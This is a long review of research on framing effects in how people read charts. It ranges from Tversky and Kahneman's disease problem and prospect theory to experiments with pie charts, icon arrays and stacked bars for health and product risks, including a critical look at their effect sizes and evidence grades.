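# Framing effects in how people read charts, and whether design can reduce them

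## Framing effects, and how a chart can produce them

A framing effect is a difference in judgement or choice between groups of people who received the same facts in different forms. Psychologists first studied the effect in sentences, but charts produce it too. Suppose that 85% of a driving instructor's students pass the test at the first attempt. One pie chart could show the 85% who pass as a red slice, with a faint outline around the rest. Another could show the 15% who fail as a red slice, again with a faint outline around the rest. Both charts give the same information, since a reader can subtract either percentage from 100 to get the other. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words*, gave Israeli undergraduates one chart or the other, with a sentence that mentioned only passing or only failing, and asked whether they would recommend the instructor to a young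 acquaintance. Those who saw the red 85% were a good deal more willing to recommend the instructor.

Research on such effects comes from separate fields, whose researchers do not always read each other's work. Psychologists of judgement and decision-making supplied the idea and most of the theory. Researchers in health-risk communication test how patients and the public understand the chance of a disease or a side effect. Visualization researchers study the chart itself, including its axes and colours.

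### Frames and the invariance principle

The vocabulary goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) used "decision frame" to mean a person's own conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities in a choice. That conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms and habits. Later researchers mostly use "frame" to mean the presentation itself, one of several ways to put the same facts in words or in a picture. The older sense still matters because a designer controls the presentation but only partly shapes the reader's conception, so no chart influences all of its readers.

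Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to positions from which someone views a landscape. A person who sees accurately will rank two mountains by height the same way from any position, and preferences should be just as stable when the frame changes. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Researchers call this the invariance principle, or description invariance. For charts, it means that two graphs from which readers can recover the same numbers should lead them to the same judgement. Researchers dispute whether every violation of the principle is a mistake.

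### The disease problem

The best-known breach comes from a problem in the 1981 paper. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most respondents (72%) chose A.

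Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble, although C is the same programme as A, and D the same as B. The respondents were university students, but Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

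A sensible person might choose either the certain programme or the gamble, since both save 200 people on average, so neither group's majority is strange on its own. The difference between the groups violates invariance, because 72% of one group and 22% of the other chose the certain programme, and only the wording differed.

Kahneman and Tversky had already built a theory that accounts for the switch, which they called prospect theory and published in 1979. In this theory people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the description can move that point. "Saved" suggests a starting position in which all 600 are lost and each survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests a starting position in which everyone is alive. From the reference point, value rises or falls along a curve that flattens as the amounts grow, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110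 to $120. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices about money:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss, where x is negative

Applying a formula fitted to money to lives is only an illustration, but it reproduces both majority choices. The score of each gamble is the probability of its nonzero outcome times the value of that outcome, because "nobody saved" and "nobody dies" both have a value of zero.

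| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | about 106 |
| One-third chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | about 93 |
| 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | about −439 |
| Two-thirds chance that 600 die | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) | about −418 |

The certain programme scores higher in the first pair and the gamble scores higher in the second, entirely because of the flattening. Saving a third of the people feels about 38% as good as saving all of them, which beats a one-in-three chance of saving all. Losing two-thirds feels about 70% as bad as losing all, which is worse than a two-in-three chance of losing all. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores in the second pair, so it cannot change their order, and if the exponent were 1 each pair would tie. The calculation leaves out the decision weights that the theory uses in place of stated probabilities.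 Tversky and Kahneman thought these weights push choices in the same direction.

Taken literally, prospect theory implies that everyone switches choices when the frame changes. But roughly a quarter of respondents in each group go against the predicted choice, and the theory does not predict how many will. Kühberger (2023) makes this criticism in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* and adds that rival theories of choice have the same problem.

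Prospect theory also has no rule for what people infer from an incomplete description, and this second gap matters more for charts. The statement "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested how much the omission contributes. DeKay gave 1,697 US adults four scenarios each: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when they read about gains and 47.5% of the time when they read about losses. When both options stated the good and the bad part in full, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Complete descriptions removed more than half of the difference, leaving about ten points. Most earlier studies had found that the difference vanished, but they were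 typically small, with fewer than 100 people reading the complete versions. A pie chart with one bright slice and one faint outline is incomplete in much the same way as "200 people will be saved".

### Types of framing

In 1998 Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth sorted framing experiments into three types that researchers still use. In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, people choose between a certain option and a gamble, with both described either as gains or as losses. In attribute framing, people rate one thing after reading a positive or negative description of one of its features. For example, Levin and Gaeth found in 1988 that people rated ground beef higher when it was described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". In goal framing, a message tries to persuade people to act by describing either the benefit of acting or the harm of not acting. For example, it might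 say "if you take this drug, you will be protected from malaria", or warn that without the drug you will be unprotected.

Most charts of a single risk or success rate involve attribute framing, as in the ground beef example. The reader forms an impression of one proportion, without choosing between a certain option and a gamble. Kühberger points out that the usual prospect-theory explanation is of little help here because it depends on people's attitudes to risk. Levin and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, in which favourable labels call up favourable associations, unfavourable labels call up unfavourable ones, and ratings shift towards those associations. Gamliel and Kreiner noted that this explanation is not limited to words. A large red area marked "pass" could also influence ratings through the associations it calls up.

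All of Levin's types are meant to be forms of equivalence framing, in which each version logically implies the other. The political scientist James Druckman distinguished this from emphasis framing, in which the versions stress different considerations. For example, government aid to the poor is both a humanitarian act and a public expense, and a speaker may stress either, but neither description implies the other. The invariance principle applies only to equivalent versions. A person who judges aid differently after hearing about its cost has learned or recalled something relevant, which does not violate the principle.

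The two kinds of framing are easy to confuse because the same word covers both, and emphasis framing dominates research on political communication. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only 10% used equivalent versions. Even experiments on goal framing often compare versions that aren't equivalent. In one experiment they describe, some people read that keeping a pollution rule would create jobs and others read that scrapping it would lead to job losses, which are two different claims about the economy.

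### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. If people rate an instructor on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.5 means the two groups differ by 0.75 points on average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kühberger compares a d of 0.60 to raising a success rate from 36% to 64%.

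Risky-choice framing has the most reliable effect-size estimates. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies and about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018, correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only significant results, and got 0.52. The increase was unexpected because such corrections normally shrink an estimate. Two large replications support the higher figure. The Many Labs project, which counted every laboratory's result whether or not it was significant, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on Cohen's h, a similar measure for comparing percentages.

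Measured in percentage points, later studies found a smaller framing effect than the original. In a 1999 meta-analysis of problems modelled on the disease problem, 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss. That 22-point gap is close to the 23.7 points in DeKay's 2026 replication and less than half the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981.

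The size of the framing effect also depends on the details of the task. Steiger and Kühberger's average effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 across designs. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, an experiment with 807 people, found a smaller but still sizeable effect when the gamble's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) pooled tests of the idea that people think of reasons for each option in turn and that the frame determines which reasons come first. Changing the order of the reasons reduced the frame's effect on choice from 0.92 to 0.39.

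For attribute framing, the type closest to most charts, there is less evidence and the averages vary more. Gamliel and Kreiner cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Piñon and Gambara, who found an average effect of 0.26 but suspected that was too low. Kühberger cites a 2021 meta-analysis of food labelling that found 0.47 overall, with 0.82 for people's attitudes to the food and 0.05 for what they intended to do about it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on positive and negative descriptions in moral questions. The average effect was 0.50, or 0.22 after allowing for publication bias. The two pie charts of the driving instructor produced an effect of 0.94, but with only about 70 students, so an average of 0.2 to 0.5 is a safer expectation for a new chart.

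Goal framing has the weakest effect of Levin's types. Kühberger reports effects of about 0.10 on persuasion and concludes that evidence for a consistent effect is lacking.

### Where a frame can sit in a chart

Someone writing a sentence about a percentage chooses little beyond which side to mention. Someone drawing a chart makes many more choices, most of which don't change the data. One is which outcome to draw, such as the passes or the failures. Another is whether to draw everyone at risk. Health communicators often use an icon array, a grid of small symbols in which the coloured ones represent the people affected. A part-to-whole display shows both the affected and the unaffected, for example 3 coloured figures among 100, while a foreground-only display shows just the 3.

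Order also matters, because readers see either the benefits or the harms first. Titles, captions and labels bring in all the verbal framing described above. A vertical axis may start at zero or just below the lowest value, which changes how steep a line looks. A colour scale may reach its darkest red at a mild level or only at an extreme one. A forecast can appear as a single line, a shaded band or a set of possible outcomes.

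Few of these choices fit neatly into Druckman's division. The two pie charts are equivalent if the reader knows that everyone either passes or fails. The foreground-only display is equivalent to the part-to-whole display only if the number at risk appears somewhere, perhaps in the caption, and the reader uses it. A shortened axis keeps all the numbers, but the reader has to check the tick marks to recover them. Charts that are equivalent for a careful reader can therefore act as emphasis frames for a hurried one. As a result, an experiment on charts often measures a change in how people weigh the facts together with a change in which facts they take in.

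### What researchers measure

Studies of charts also differ in the response they record, and the older literature uses "risk perception" for several of these responses. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) distinguish probability perception from probability feeling. Probability perception is how large a stated chance seems to the reader, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10, and probability feeling is how worried the chance makes the reader. They avoid the word "risk" on its own because epidemiologists use it for a probability and environmental scientists for a hazard multiplied by its probability.

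Another response is severity judgement, which is how serious or large the reader thinks an outcome, a difference or a trend is. Responses also include choice, as in the disease problem, and behaviour, though researchers more often ask people what they intend to do than observe what they do.

A frame can shift one of these responses without changing another. Sahn and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of US adults true figures on school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution and access to hospitals. People told what share had the bad outcome were more worried and angrier than people told what share had the good one, and they judged the problem more serious and more deserving of government attention. In parallel experiments, other respondents read about a policy that would either raise the good share or lower the bad one, and their support did not differ. The food studies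 found a similar split between attitudes and intentions.

Emotion may be part of the link between impression and action. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 5,772 participants, found that messages about gains raised positive feelings (effect size 0.31) and messages about losses raised negative ones (0.22). Positive feelings in turn made the gain messages somewhat more persuasive. The effects at each step were modest, which fits the tiny average effect of goal framing. A chart that makes a danger look bigger may well not change people's behavior, and an experiment that measures only impressions cannot show whether it does.

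### The grades in the Making Numbers Meaningful review

Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews led by Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, collects much of the evidence on health graphics. The 2025 article by Ancker and colleagues covers point tasks, in which a reader looks for a single probability, such as the chance that a cancer will return. Of its 466 findings, drawn from 161 articles, 282 concern probability perceptions and feelings, and only 67 concern intentions or behaviour. The companion article by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, covers whether readers can identify, recall or calculate with a number. Separate articles cover trends over time and comparisons between probabilities.

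The reviewers first assessed each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as randomization, missing data and how well the sample represented the population. A panel of experts then gave every finding a credibility score from 1 to 10, based on that risk, sample size, statistical methods, effect size and whether the comparison was fair. Scores of 7 or more count as high and scores of 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate. The reviewers record findings that score 4 or below but don't use them in the conclusions. The grade for each conclusion depends on how many credible findings there are and whether they agree.

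| Grade | What the findings look like |
|---|---|
| Strong | Two or more of high credibility, or a mix of high and moderate, that agree |
| Moderate | Two or more of moderate credibility that agree; or two or more of moderate to high credibility, some showing the effect and others showing none |
| Weak | Two or more of moderate credibility, some showing the effect and others showing none; or a single finding of high credibility |
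| Insufficient, too few | Only low-credibility findings, or one of moderate credibility |
| Insufficient, conflicting | Significant effects in opposite directions |

A grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The reviewers rate the evidence as strong that a chance expressed as "1 in 10" seems larger and more worrying than the same chance expressed as 10% or 10 in 100. They also rate the evidence as strong that 10% and 10 in 100 worry people equally. The grades also involve judgement. For the "1 in 10" conclusion, 16 findings showed the effect and 6 findings of moderate to high credibility did not. Under a strict reading of the written rule, that mixture would seem to warrant a moderate grade.

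The review included only studies that compared at least two formats, tested lay adults, and measured an outcome in numbers, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary from the same project. These conditions excluded many good human-factors studies. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, another article from the project, the team searched the databases up to January 2019 and updated the search on 10 September 2020, so the review does not grade chart experiments published since then.

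## Showing the positive or the negative outcome

Anyone who charts a single percentage has to choose whether to show the outcome people hope for or the one they want to avoid. Writers face the same choice in a sentence, and researchers have studied it there for much longer. Those results give a baseline for judging whether a chart strengthens or weakens the framing effect.

### What the wording does to perceived chances

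In the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker and colleagues separated welcome events, such as a vaccine working, from unwelcome ones, such as a side effect. They collected 11 findings of moderate or high credibility on welcome events. In every one, people judged the event more likely when they read the chance that it would happen than when they read the chance that it would not. For example, a treatment described as having a 90% chance of success seems more likely to work than one described as having a 10% chance of failure. The reviewers rate this evidence as strong, but the findings are not fully independent, because four of the 11 come from one article about how people interpret clinical trial results.

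Findings on unwelcome events are mixed. In four, people judged a harm more likely when the text gave the chance of suffering it than when it gave the chance of escaping it. In four others, the wording made no detectable difference, including one from a randomized trial in which patients attending for bone density scans read about their fracture risk. No finding went in the opposite direction, and the reviewers rate the evidence as moderate. Two more findings, on probability feelings, showed no effect.

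Wording also affects what people say they would do. They are more willing to choose a therapy when they read how many patients survive rather than how many die, and less willing to take a drug when they read how many people have side effects rather than how many don't. The reviewers rate the evidence for both statements as strong, but they count only three findings for each. One of the three on benefits, from an experiment on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, was that the wording changed how effective people thought the vaccine was but not their intentions. The reviewers found only one result on actual behaviour, which was self-reported, and call the evidence insufficient. A systematic review published by Cochrane, covering 35 studies with 16,342 people, concluded that attribute and goal framing may have little if any effect on the behaviour of health consumers.

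### Rare side effects

Harms are often rare, which may be one reason the findings are mixed. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) had 244 adults read online descriptions of four fictional medicines, each with one possible side effect. For the flu vaccine, one group read that fever had a "10% chance of occurring" and another that it had a 90% chance of not occurring. Two more groups read the same chances as "1 in 10" and "9 in 10". Each person saw the same style of wording for all four medicines. After each description, people estimated their own risk of the side effect from 0% to 100%.

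Negative wording raised these estimates for three of the four medicines, and the effect shrank as the stated chance fell. Kube and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the wording explains after variation due to the number format is removed. With two wordings, it converts roughly to Cohen's d by the formula d = 2√(η²/(1 − η²)).

| Medicine and side effect | Stated chance | Partial eta squared | Approximate d | p value |
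|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine, fever | 10% | 0.097 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |
| Antidepressant, palpitations | 1% | 0.074 | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Painkiller, dizziness | 0.1% | 0.036 | 0.39 | 0.005 |
| Diarrhoea medicine, headache | 0.01% | 0.008 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The pattern is regular, but the experiment can't show that rarity caused it. Each chance belonged to a different medicine and side effect, so wording might affect people's answers about fever more than their answers about headache. The answer scale is a bigger problem because it accepted only whole percentages. A person who took the 0.01% figure at face value had to answer 0 or 1, and a scale that coarse would hide most differences between readers of the two wordings.

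People also estimated their own risk as well above the stated chance. The instructions told them that the figures were averages, that individual risk varies and that they should use their own reasoning. The experiment therefore measured how much the wording changed people's forecasts of their own risk, which are less closely tied to the printed number than judgments of its size.

A higher forecast might have physical consequences, because expecting unpleasant symptoms can cause them. This is called the nocebo effect. Kube and colleagues looked for it in a laboratory with 179 people who believed they were getting a painkilling cream, which in fact had no active ingredient. The experimenter warned that itching occurs in 25% of people, occurs in 1 out of 4, does not occur in 75%, or does not occur in 3 out of 4.

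Participants who heard the negative wording estimated their own chance of itching at about 34% on average, compared with 28% for those who heard the positive wording. The difference was in the same direction as online but was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). Shortly after the experimenter applied the cream, about 11% of participants reported itching, all of it mild. The wording had no significant effect on how much itching they reported (p = 0.78).

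A follow-up with 110 people left out positive wording and compared a warning that 60% of people itch, a warning that 6 out of 10 do, and no mention of itching. The warned groups expected more itching than the control group but did not report more. If a plain warning of a 60% chance produces no extra itching, the same setup is unlikely to reveal an effect of how the warning is worded. Kube and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and suggest that the soothing feel of a cream may have worked against the warning. Other experiments have had mixed results, so whether wording changes symptoms is still an open question. In a 2018 trial by Webster, Weinman and Rubin, for example, positively worded leaflets reduced the number of side effects that people reported.

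### One coloured slice

The red pie charts of the driving instructor came from the first of three experiments in which Gamliel and Kreiner tested whether a chart strengthens or weakens the effect of words. Half of the 141 undergraduates saw a chart, and the other half read a sentence saying either that 85% of the instructor's students pass at the first attempt or that 15% fail. Everyone then answered the question "Would you recommend this driving instructor to your acquaintance?" on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

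Using charts instead of sentences did not significantly reduce the framing effect, which was large for both (1.08 for sentences and 0.94 for charts; p = 0.79 for the difference). Students who saw a chart were somewhat more willing to recommend the instructor than those who read a sentence, whichever outcome was highlighted (d = 0.37).

The effect of 0.94 reflects both the red slice and the sentence beside the chart, which gave no percentage but was also one-sided. A student who saw 15% in red also read about "a driving instructor some of whose students fail". Because the wording and the colour changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that replacing a number with a picture doesn't protect readers from framing when the picture stresses the same side as the words.

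The pie charts may understate the framing effect of one-sided charts. A faint outline completed each circle, so readers could see the other outcome if they looked for it. Gamliel and Kreiner predicted that a bar chart, which gives less indication of the missing part, would produce a larger effect, but they did not test this.

### Both outcomes in words

An obvious remedy is to mention both outcomes. In their second experiment, Gamliel and Kreiner approached 155 passengers at a train station in Israel. Some read the one-sided sentences from the first experiment. Others read that 85% of the instructor's students pass while 15% fail, or that 15% fail while 85% pass. These two versions differ only in which outcome comes first.

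The complete sentences still produced a framing effect of 0.52, against 0.62 for the one-sided ones. People seem to have been swayed by whichever outcome came first. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.98, so the true effect of order could be slight or large. In the HPV vaccine experiment, Bigman, Cappella and Hornik (2010) described the vaccine as effective against the strains that cause 70% of cervical cancers, as ineffective against those that cause 30%, or both. People who read only the positive statement thought the vaccine more effective than people who read only the negative one, but when people read both, in either order, the difference was no longer significant. Gamliel and Kreiner point out that few researchers had tested complete statements and that their own result needs replicating.

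### Both outcomes in the chart

The third experiment, with 149 more passengers, combined complete sentences with pie charts. The text always mentioned both passing and failing, in one order or the other, and only the chart showed the percentages. Half of the passengers saw a pie with a single red slice and a faint outline, as before. The other half saw a pie with both slices strongly coloured, one red and one green.

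The framing effect was 0.36 with a single red slice (p = 0.12) and −0.25 with two coloured slices (p = 0.29), and neither was significant. The minus sign means that people who read about failing first, and saw failures in red, were slightly more willing to recommend the instructor. Gamliel and Kreiner conclude that the framing bias was "totally eliminated" when both the wording and the chart showed both outcomes.

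The non-significant result doesn't show that the bias disappeared, because such results are also common when a small bias remains and the groups are small. With about 37 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly −0.7 to 0.2. This excludes an ordinary framing effect of 0.5, but not a small effect in the usual direction or a fairly large one in reverse. An experiment needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and with 37 per group the chance is about one in four.

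The experiment also did not clearly show that two coloured slices work better than one. The test comparing the framing effects for the two kinds of chart gave p = 0.065, just above the usual threshold. Gamliel and Kreiner also describe the chart with one red slice as reducing the bias, but the intervals are wide enough that its effect of 0.36 is hard to distinguish from the 0.52 they found for the same kind of sentence without a chart.

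The best evidence for the balanced chart comes from comparing two experiments. The framing effect was 0.52 with complete sentences alone and −0.25 with complete sentences and a balanced chart. The difference of 0.77 has an interval from about 0.1 to 1.4, so the chart probably reduced the bias. But passengers were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, and framing effects vary from sample to sample. The same pair of one-sided sentences produced an effect of 1.08 among the undergraduates and 0.62 among the passengers.

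The colours may also account for part of the small reversal. The positive version of the balanced chart showed passes in red and failures in green, while the negative version showed failures in red and passes in green. Because people commonly associate red with bad results and green with good ones, readers may have found the negative version more reassuring. A version with neutral colours would test this.

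### The same chart beside both wordings

Three years earlier, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010) had reported a more encouraging result for charts in *How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health*. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 492 people in the United States and 495 in Germany. Each person judged two imaginary patients who needed equally dangerous operations. The text said that 9 in 1,000 people die from Mr. Roe's operation and that 991 in 1,000 survive Mr. Smythe's. People rated each operation on a four-point scale from "not risky at all" to "very risky", with unrelated questions in between, and half of them read about Mr. Smythe first.

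About a fifth of the participants saw only these numbers. The rest also saw a pie chart, an icon array, or a bar graph with horizontal or vertical bars. They saw the same type of chart for both patients, and every chart showed both the 9 deaths and the 991 survivors. In a later book, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero describe the full design, including a nine-question test of numeracy, or skill with numbers. They classed people with six or fewer correct answers as less numerate.

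Without a chart, less numerate people often rated Mr. Smythe's operation as the safer one, while more numerate people often gave both the same rating. Pie charts and both kinds of bar graph almost removed the difference in ratings among less numerate people, but icon arrays reduced it less. The charts changed little for more numerate people because they showed little bias without them. The pattern was the same in both countries.

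The pies and bars may have removed the framing effect partly by making the deaths hard to see. A slice for 9 people in 1,000 covers about three degrees of a circle, and in a bar 10 centimetres long the deaths take up less than a millimetre. Readers may have seen a shape that was practically all survivors and rated both operations as safe. In an icon array each death is a separate figure that a reader can pick out, so the deaths may have influenced the ratings more. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic analysed the difference between each person's two ratings, which can't distinguish this explanation from better understanding.

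Their design also differs from the driving-instructor experiments in ways that affect the size of the bias. Each person judged both wordings, so an attentive reader could notice that the two statements match and answer consistently. Repeating the chart beside each statement makes this easier. Gamliel and Kreiner showed each wording to a separate group, so their participants couldn't compare the two.

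The table sets the results side by side. The intervals for Gamliel and Kreiner are calculations from their published effect sizes and group sizes.

| Words | Chart | Experiment | Framing effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | None | Gamliel and Kreiner, students | 1.08 (0.6 to 1.6) |
| One outcome | None | Gamliel and Kreiner, passengers | 0.62 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| One outcome | Same outcome in red | Gamliel and Kreiner, students | 0.94 (0.4 to 1.4) |
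| Both, order varied | None | Gamliel and Kreiner, passengers | 0.52 (0.1 to 1.0) |
| Both, order varied | One outcome in red | Gamliel and Kreiner, passengers | 0.36 (−0.1 to 0.8) |
| Both, order varied | Both outcomes coloured | Gamliel and Kreiner, passengers | −0.25 (−0.7 to 0.2) |
| One outcome | Both outcomes, same chart for each wording | Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, less numerate people | Almost none with pies and bars, some with icon arrays |

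The two sets of results are compatible because the studies used charts differently. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic kept the picture the same while changing the sentence, so every reader could see the outcome that the sentence left out. In Gamliel and Kreiner's first experiment, the picture changed with the sentence and highlighted the same outcome. A chart that gives both outcomes full weight can weaken the effect of a one-sided sentence, but a chart that highlights one outcome leaves that effect in place. Neither pair of researchers changed which outcome the chart highlighted while keeping the wording the same, which would show most directly how much a coloured slice contributes.

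### Associations or attention

Researchers have two main explanations for why a missing or faded outcome matters to readers who could work it out. The first is the association account of Levin and his colleagues, which Gamliel and Kreiner used to explain their results. According to this account, showing one outcome produces only positive or only negative associations, while showing both produces a mixture.

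The other explanation is that readers pay attention to the outcome shown and neglect its complement, even though they could work it out by subtraction. On this account, people react to "15% fail" mainly because they aren't thinking of the 85% who pass, rather than because the word "fail" upsets them. Attention explains the results for balanced charts equally well, since a strongly coloured slice is hard to neglect, so the driving-instructor experiments can't show which explanation is right.

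In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2018) tried to test the effect of attention directly. Before people rated something described as, say, 75% successful or 25% unsuccessful, they answered a question meant to turn their attention to the opposite outcome. The framing bias disappeared when the question was about the thing they were to rate, but shrank only moderately when it was about something else.

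This is good evidence that people neglect the complement unless something prompts them to consider it. It is weaker evidence that associations play no role, because a question about failures directs attention to the failures and also brings up any unpleasant associations with failing. Kreiner and Gamliel accept that associations may also contribute.

The wording of the rating question can have a similar influence. *The Role of Attention in Framing*, a 2026 conference paper by Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner, reports three experiments in which people answered either a positive question ("how good?") or a negative one ("how bad?") about information in text or in a graph. Positive questions drew more favourable ratings. When the question clashed with the frame, the framing bias shrank in text and disappeared in graphs. Gamliel and colleagues explain this difference by attention. They argue that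 readers asked "how bad?" about positive information look for the negative part, which they can see in a graph but have to calculate from a sentence.

If they are right, the usual survey question is part of the frame. "Would you recommend this instructor?" is a positive question and "How risky is this operation?" is a negative one. This difference is another reason to be careful when comparing the instructor experiments with the surgery experiment.

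In *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2023) ran three experiments that encouraged some people to answer quickly and others to answer accurately, and also varied the size of the percentage. The framing bias was larger under time pressure. People's ratings still followed the size of the percentage, so framing shifts ratings without replacing people's reading of the number. Time pressure changed how closely ratings tracked the percentage only when the frame was negative.

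Kreiner and Gamliel interpret the results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the gist of information and its exact form. The gist of "15% fail" might be "some people fail here", which would produce the bias, while the exact figure lets the reader tell 15% from 30%. In this account, quick answers rely more on gist. Someone glancing at a chart is in much the same position as the hurried participants, although these experiments don't show how far the result carries over to everyday reading.

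*Are highly numerate individuals invulnerable to attribute framing bias?* (Kreiner and Gamliel, 2017) compared framing in numbers and in graphs. People's numeracy affected how strongly the frame biased them when the information came as numbers, but had no similar influence when it came as a graph, and the graphs produced a significant bias. Attention would also explain this result. A plausible reason is that a numerate person who reads "15% fail" thinks of 85% almost automatically, whereas a coloured area doesn't prompt any subtraction. The more numerate people in the surgery experiment also resisted the frame when they had only numbers, and the charts in that experiment showed both outcomes. When a chart highlights one outcome, being good with numbers may give a reader little advantage.

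## Showing only the people harmed, or everyone at risk

Researchers call the people harmed the foreground and everyone at risk the background. The driving instructor's pie charts had a faint outline around the coloured slice, so readers could see that something was missing. Charts of accidents and diseases often show only the foreground, without an outline, and give the number at risk only in a title or caption. Omitting the background matters most when a harm is rare, because a chart of everyone at risk would consist almost entirely of people who escape the harm.

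### The toothpaste experiments

Suppose that 30 of every 5,000 people who use a standard toothpaste develop serious gum disease, and that an improved toothpaste cuts the number to 15. If a chart's bars show only the people who develop the disease, the second bar is half as tall as the first. If each bar instead represents all 5,000 users and stands 10 centimetres tall, the part showing those with the disease shrinks from 0.6 millimetres to 0.3. Both charts are accurate, because the improved toothpaste halves the risk but lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points, from 0.6% to 0.3%.

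In 1997, Eric Stone, J. Frank Yates and Andrew Parker used this example and a similar one about tyre blowouts to ask how much people would pay for the safer product. People offered more when they saw stick figures for the 30 and 15 victims than when they saw the numbers. Asterisks and bar graphs had similar effects. *The Greater Ability of Graphical Versus Numerical Displays to Increase Risk Avoidance* (Schirillo and Stone, 2005) found that asterisks drew higher offers than numbers for risk reductions from 3% to 97%.

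This looked like a general advantage of pictures over numbers in persuading people to avoid risk. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, suspected that the advantage came from drawing only the victims. They repeated the experiment with 268 students and added pie charts that showed the victims as a slice of the 5,000 users. In a second experiment, with 414 students, they compared numbers, ordinary bars, and stacked bars that showed the victims as a section of all 5,000. The standard toothpaste cost $2.29. Students also rated the size of the risk reduction from 1 (none) to 7 (incredibly big).

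| Experiment | Format | What it draws | Average offer | Premium over $2.29 | Rated size of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asterisks | Victims only | $3.60 | $1.31 | 4.07 |
| 1 | Numbers | Nothing | $3.39 | $1.10 | 3.93 |
| 1 | Pie charts | Victims and everyone at risk | $2.99 | $0.70 | 2.97 |
| 2 | Bars | Victims only | $3.94 | $1.65 | 4.45 |
| 2 | Numbers | Nothing | $3.23 | $0.94 | 3.90 |
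| 2 | Stacked bars | Victims and everyone at risk | $3.12 | $0.83 | 3.27 |

Drawing all 5,000 people removed the extra risk avoidance in both experiments. Students who saw stacked bars offered about as much as those who saw numbers, and students who saw pie charts offered significantly less. The premium for ordinary bars was twice that for stacked bars. Ratings of the risk reduction followed the same order as the offers, which suggests the format changed how big the improvement seemed.

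The evidence that pictures of victims alone work better than numbers is less consistent. The 71-cent advantage of bars was significant (p < 0.001), but the 21-cent advantage of asterisks was not (p = 0.09). Offers varied about three times as much in the bar group as in the other two groups, so a few very high offers probably raised its average. Stone and colleagues ran their tests on the logarithms of the prices to limit the influence of such answers.

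The pie charts had a different weakness because their slices, like those in the surgery experiment, were too thin for readers to tell how many victims they represented. The second experiment printed the numbers on the bars to address this, and drawing everyone at risk still removed the effect.

### Salience and proportional reasoning

Stone and colleagues explained their results by salience, or how strongly a feature attracts attention. In their account, a picture of only the victims draws attention to the 30 and the 15 and away from the 5,000, which appears only as a number. The risk then seems moderately large and the improvement substantial. When the chart also depicts the 5,000, readers spread their attention more evenly and the risk looks small.

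The rival account is about proportional reasoning. A reader has to relate the 30 to the 5,000 to see that the risk is small, and this is easier when both come in the same form. The reader can then form a fraction from two numbers or see one area as part of another. Both are harder with a row of 30 asterisks next to the printed number 5,000.

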